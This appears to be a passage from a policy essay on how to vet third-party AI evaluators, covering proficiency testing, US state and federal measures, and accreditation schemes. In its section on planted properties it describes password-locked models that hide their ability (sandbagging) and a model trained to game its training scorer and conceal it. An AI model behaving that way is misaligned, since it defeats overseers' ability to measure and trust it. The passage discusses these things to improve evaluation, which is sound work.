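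An organiser could reduce the problem by running two rounds. In the first, every laboratory uses the same prompt, tools and number of attempts, so a large z does suggest a mistake. The expected spread could be much smaller in this round, perhaps 1 point, because the three institutes' arithmetic scores were that close once they had corrected their software. In the second round, each laboratory tries to get the highest score it can from the model. The organiser then asks another laboratory to repeat the method that produced the highest score. If the score holds up, it becomes the new agreed value, and the laboratories that scored lower can learn from the method.

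Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding proficiency tests among ordinary cases, another refinement from forensic science. People may work harder when they know somebody is checking them, so an open test can overstate the quality of their normal work. Evaluators have the same worry about models. The test would be easiest to hide from evaluators who work through an interface, because an embedded team would soon notice that the supposed developer had no staff to interview.

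### Models with planted properties

Even a repeated high score may understate what a model can do. An organiser can get a more reliable answer by building a known property into a model and asking participants to find it. Chemists already use a similar method. NIST sells peanut butter with a certified composition, and a food laboratory can analyse it and compare its result with the certificate.

For capability tests, the planted property could be a hidden skill. In 2024, researchers at Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge trained "password-locked" models, which behaved like much weaker models unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password. In a proficiency test, the organiser could measure such a model's score with the password, say 75%, and then give the laboratories the model but not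 the password. A laboratory that reported 74% would pass, even if the other seven reported about 60%.

The 75% is only what the organiser got out of the model, so a laboratory that reported 80% might have found something the organiser missed. The test also covers just one reason for a low score, which is that somebody has locked the model. Real evaluators more often miss ability because their tools are poor.

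Organisers can also plant hidden goals in a model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used during its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. A ranking of these teams would partly have reflected their access rather than their skill, so every participant in a proficiency test should get the same access.

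One model isn't enough to measure an evaluator's reliability. A laboratory given 20 models, ten with a planted fault, might catch eight of the ten and raise a false alarm about one of the others. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the organiser would need many more models, or several rounds, for a precise estimate.

The main doubt is whether planted faults resemble natural ones. A fault deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that developed unnoticed over months of ordinary training. Laboratories would also learn the organiser's habits. A pass would show that an evaluator can find the kinds of fault people have thought of planting, and a failure would be a good reason not to hire the evaluator. Making and storing these models would be fairly familiar work for a metrology institute.

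### American laws and bills

American legislators have begun to decide who may assess AI, although most of these checks do not exist yet. Several of their measures call the approved assessors independent verification organisations. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey, which describes the position in October 2026, and on the text of SB 813 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| Measure | Status | Who approves evaluators | Must developers undergo assessment? |
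|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Same agency, through a register | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five bodies | No, it is a voluntary pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Nobody specified | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
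| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | The draft outlines audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year, if it passes |

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The text requires only that the agency have its criteria and procedures ready by 1 January 2028, although Kalkar and colleagues treat 2028 as the deadline for designating organisations. Applicants will have to list their staff's qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must also decide when to suspend a designation, and must consider conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses among the possible reasons.

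The law lets an evaluator take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company.

An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. If a certified model injured somebody or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome. I think they were right, because the presumption would have most benefited the developer that found the least demanding certifier, and no method yet exists for telling which certifiers are demanding. Without the presumption, however,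 developers have little reason to volunteer.

AB 1405 bars anyone who isn't on California's register of auditors from carrying out "covered" audits from 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That sounds more like the work of a certifier than of a hacking laboratory, and an evaluator that only measures what a model can do may fall outside the definition. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Registration will be little evidence of skill, though, unless it requires a practical test.

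Illinois has the only enacted law in the table that requires assessment. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law names no body to decide who is competent. The first audits are due in 2028, when California will only just have finished its criteria. A developer will therefore presumably choose its own auditor and justify the choice afterwards if challenged. California's designation could eventually serve as evidence in Illinois, although neither state has to accept the other's judgement.

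The federal proposals would give the decision to the Commerce Department. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has one chapter on CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, and another on independent verification and whistleblower protection. CAISI would license the evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues think that a body with this power should not evaluate models itself, but CAISI does. If a private laboratory found that CAISI had underestimated a model, it would be contradicting the office that renews its licence. NIST could avoid this conflict by moving the licensing to NVLAP, a separate programme through which it already accredits laboratories. CAISI would need a bigger budget in either case.

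The draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would encourage new firms to enter the field, since one lawsuit over a frontier model could ruin a small evaluator. But it would also prevent people harmed by a carelessly tested model from bringing negligence claims like those that patients with PIP breast implants brought against the implants' certifier. The licensing office would therefore have to catch carelessness itself.

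### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from breaking into other systems;
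2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether the controls work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

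The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An auditor could read the internal team's records and interview its members, much as in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, while an evaluator could attack the filters to see what gets through. A company could keep its promise by choosing only the audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains more broadly that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which certified the management of IBM's Granite models and sells the accredited assurance that stricter rules would favour. The complaint is still correct, as the four layers show. Desai also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to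 assess every part of an AI system.

A second commercial auditor asked for rules three days later. In its summary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) openly states the interest behind the request, which is that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The public shares that interest.

Eleven days before the accord, AI Evaluator Forum proposed stricter terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says a frontier company should not own or govern its embedded evaluators, pay them according to their findings, or have other significant business with them. It also says evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

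Whether Accenture could serve as Anthropic's outside evaluator depends on which rule applies. It could under the accord, but not under the letter's conditions, because the two companies sell services together. Under SB 813, the answer would depend on criteria that California has yet to write.

### A British roadmap, an American clearinghouse and four levels

Britain treated the problem as a matter of industrial policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in its 2025 roadmap that the country's AI assurance market could grow from about £1 billion to more than £18.8 billion a year by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption disappeared. At that growth rate, roughly 30% a year, many of the firms would be new. In the roadmap, the department considered three ways to maintain their quality: certifying professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the organisations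 they work for.

Certifying people is probably the quickest option, because an exam needs less agreement than a standard test procedure. It also suits a field of small teams. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar credential and cite one that privacy professionals must renew every two years. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release about ten new versions of its best models between renewals. A certified expert can also still produce a weak report if the developer allows only three days for the work.

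Process certification would cover the procedure, but someone has to settle the procedure first. Accreditation covers staff, equipment, methods and impartiality. A buyer would learn the most from accreditation, but it would also take the longest, since UKAS usually needs six to twelve months even in established fields.

None of the three options changes who picks the evaluator. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each job. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it would rather have the government oversee private auditors than do all the testing. It overstates the need a little when it says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies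 and the vendors they select, because the British and American institutes have published their own tests of Chinese models.

The clearinghouse's weakness is that membership is voluntary. A developer with a good safety record would gain from joining, but one with something to hide could stay out. Large buyers could discourage this by buying only from members. If the federal government did so, for example, developers that stayed out would lose federal sales.

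Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which describe audits rather than auditors. The levels differ in how much the auditors take on trust, from relying heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest to a point at the highest where they could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the next one, with deeper access, as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier.

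These levels would fit well with accreditation. An evaluator could be accredited for cyber tests at the lowest level, and its reports would give both the accreditation and the level. If a report left out the level, readers might assume that a highly qualified evaluator had seen everything. Brundage and colleagues also want tiered certifications for auditors, with endorsements for specialities, and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

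A non-profit would have some protection from the kind of political pressure CAISI has experienced. It would also not be bound by government pay scales, which matters if it has to hire people who can tell good elicitation from bad.

### Would accreditation freeze immature methods?

The main argument against all this is that it comes too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two laws partly because national and international standards for AI were still developing.

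Accreditation can hold back better methods without anyone intending it. Suppose a body accredits ten laboratories in 2027 to run one particular simulated network attack, and customers start to ask for that test. Two years later the best models finish every step, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. But the laboratories have already paid for the equipment and paperwork, and a newcomer with a harder test has no accreditation, so the old test could stay in use long afterwards.

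Kalkar and colleagues reply that designation can come in stages. At first, the approving body would check only what it can judge now, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the field and documented quality management. Using a validated method would become a condition once validated methods exist. A staged scheme for hacking tests might look like this:

| Stage | What the approving body checks | What the approval would mean |
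|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Staff, security, conflicts of interest, record keeping | The evaluator runs tests carefully and documents them |
| After several proficiency tests | Results on shared models, including ones with planted properties | Its scores agree with verified ones within a stated margin |
| After validation studies | Evidence that the test predicts success in realistic attacks | Its scores support a conclusion about risk |

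Accreditation bodies can also grant a laboratory a flexible scope, which lets it introduce or modify methods within a defined field without a new assessment each time, as long as it validates them by an agreed procedure. An evaluator could then replace an outdated benchmark in weeks. Ohio's HB 628, a bill introduced in December 2025, would let the state revoke a licence if the holder's methods became obsolete. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly.

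The staged approach answers most of the objection. Good logs, secure computers and a ban on tuning prompts to the final questions will still be useful after today's benchmarks fall out of use, so a body that checks for them locks in very little that may later need to change. Waiting also seems unlikely to help, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 whether or not anyone knows which auditors are competent.

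People could still read too much into first-stage approval. An evaluator with that approval could advertise itself as "accredited for frontier AI" before anyone had shown that its tests predict anything. The approving body could require evaluators to state their stage next to the word "accredited" on every report. It could also let first-stage approvals expire after two years unless the evaluator had taken part in a proficiency test, so that good record keeping alone would not be enough to keep the approval.
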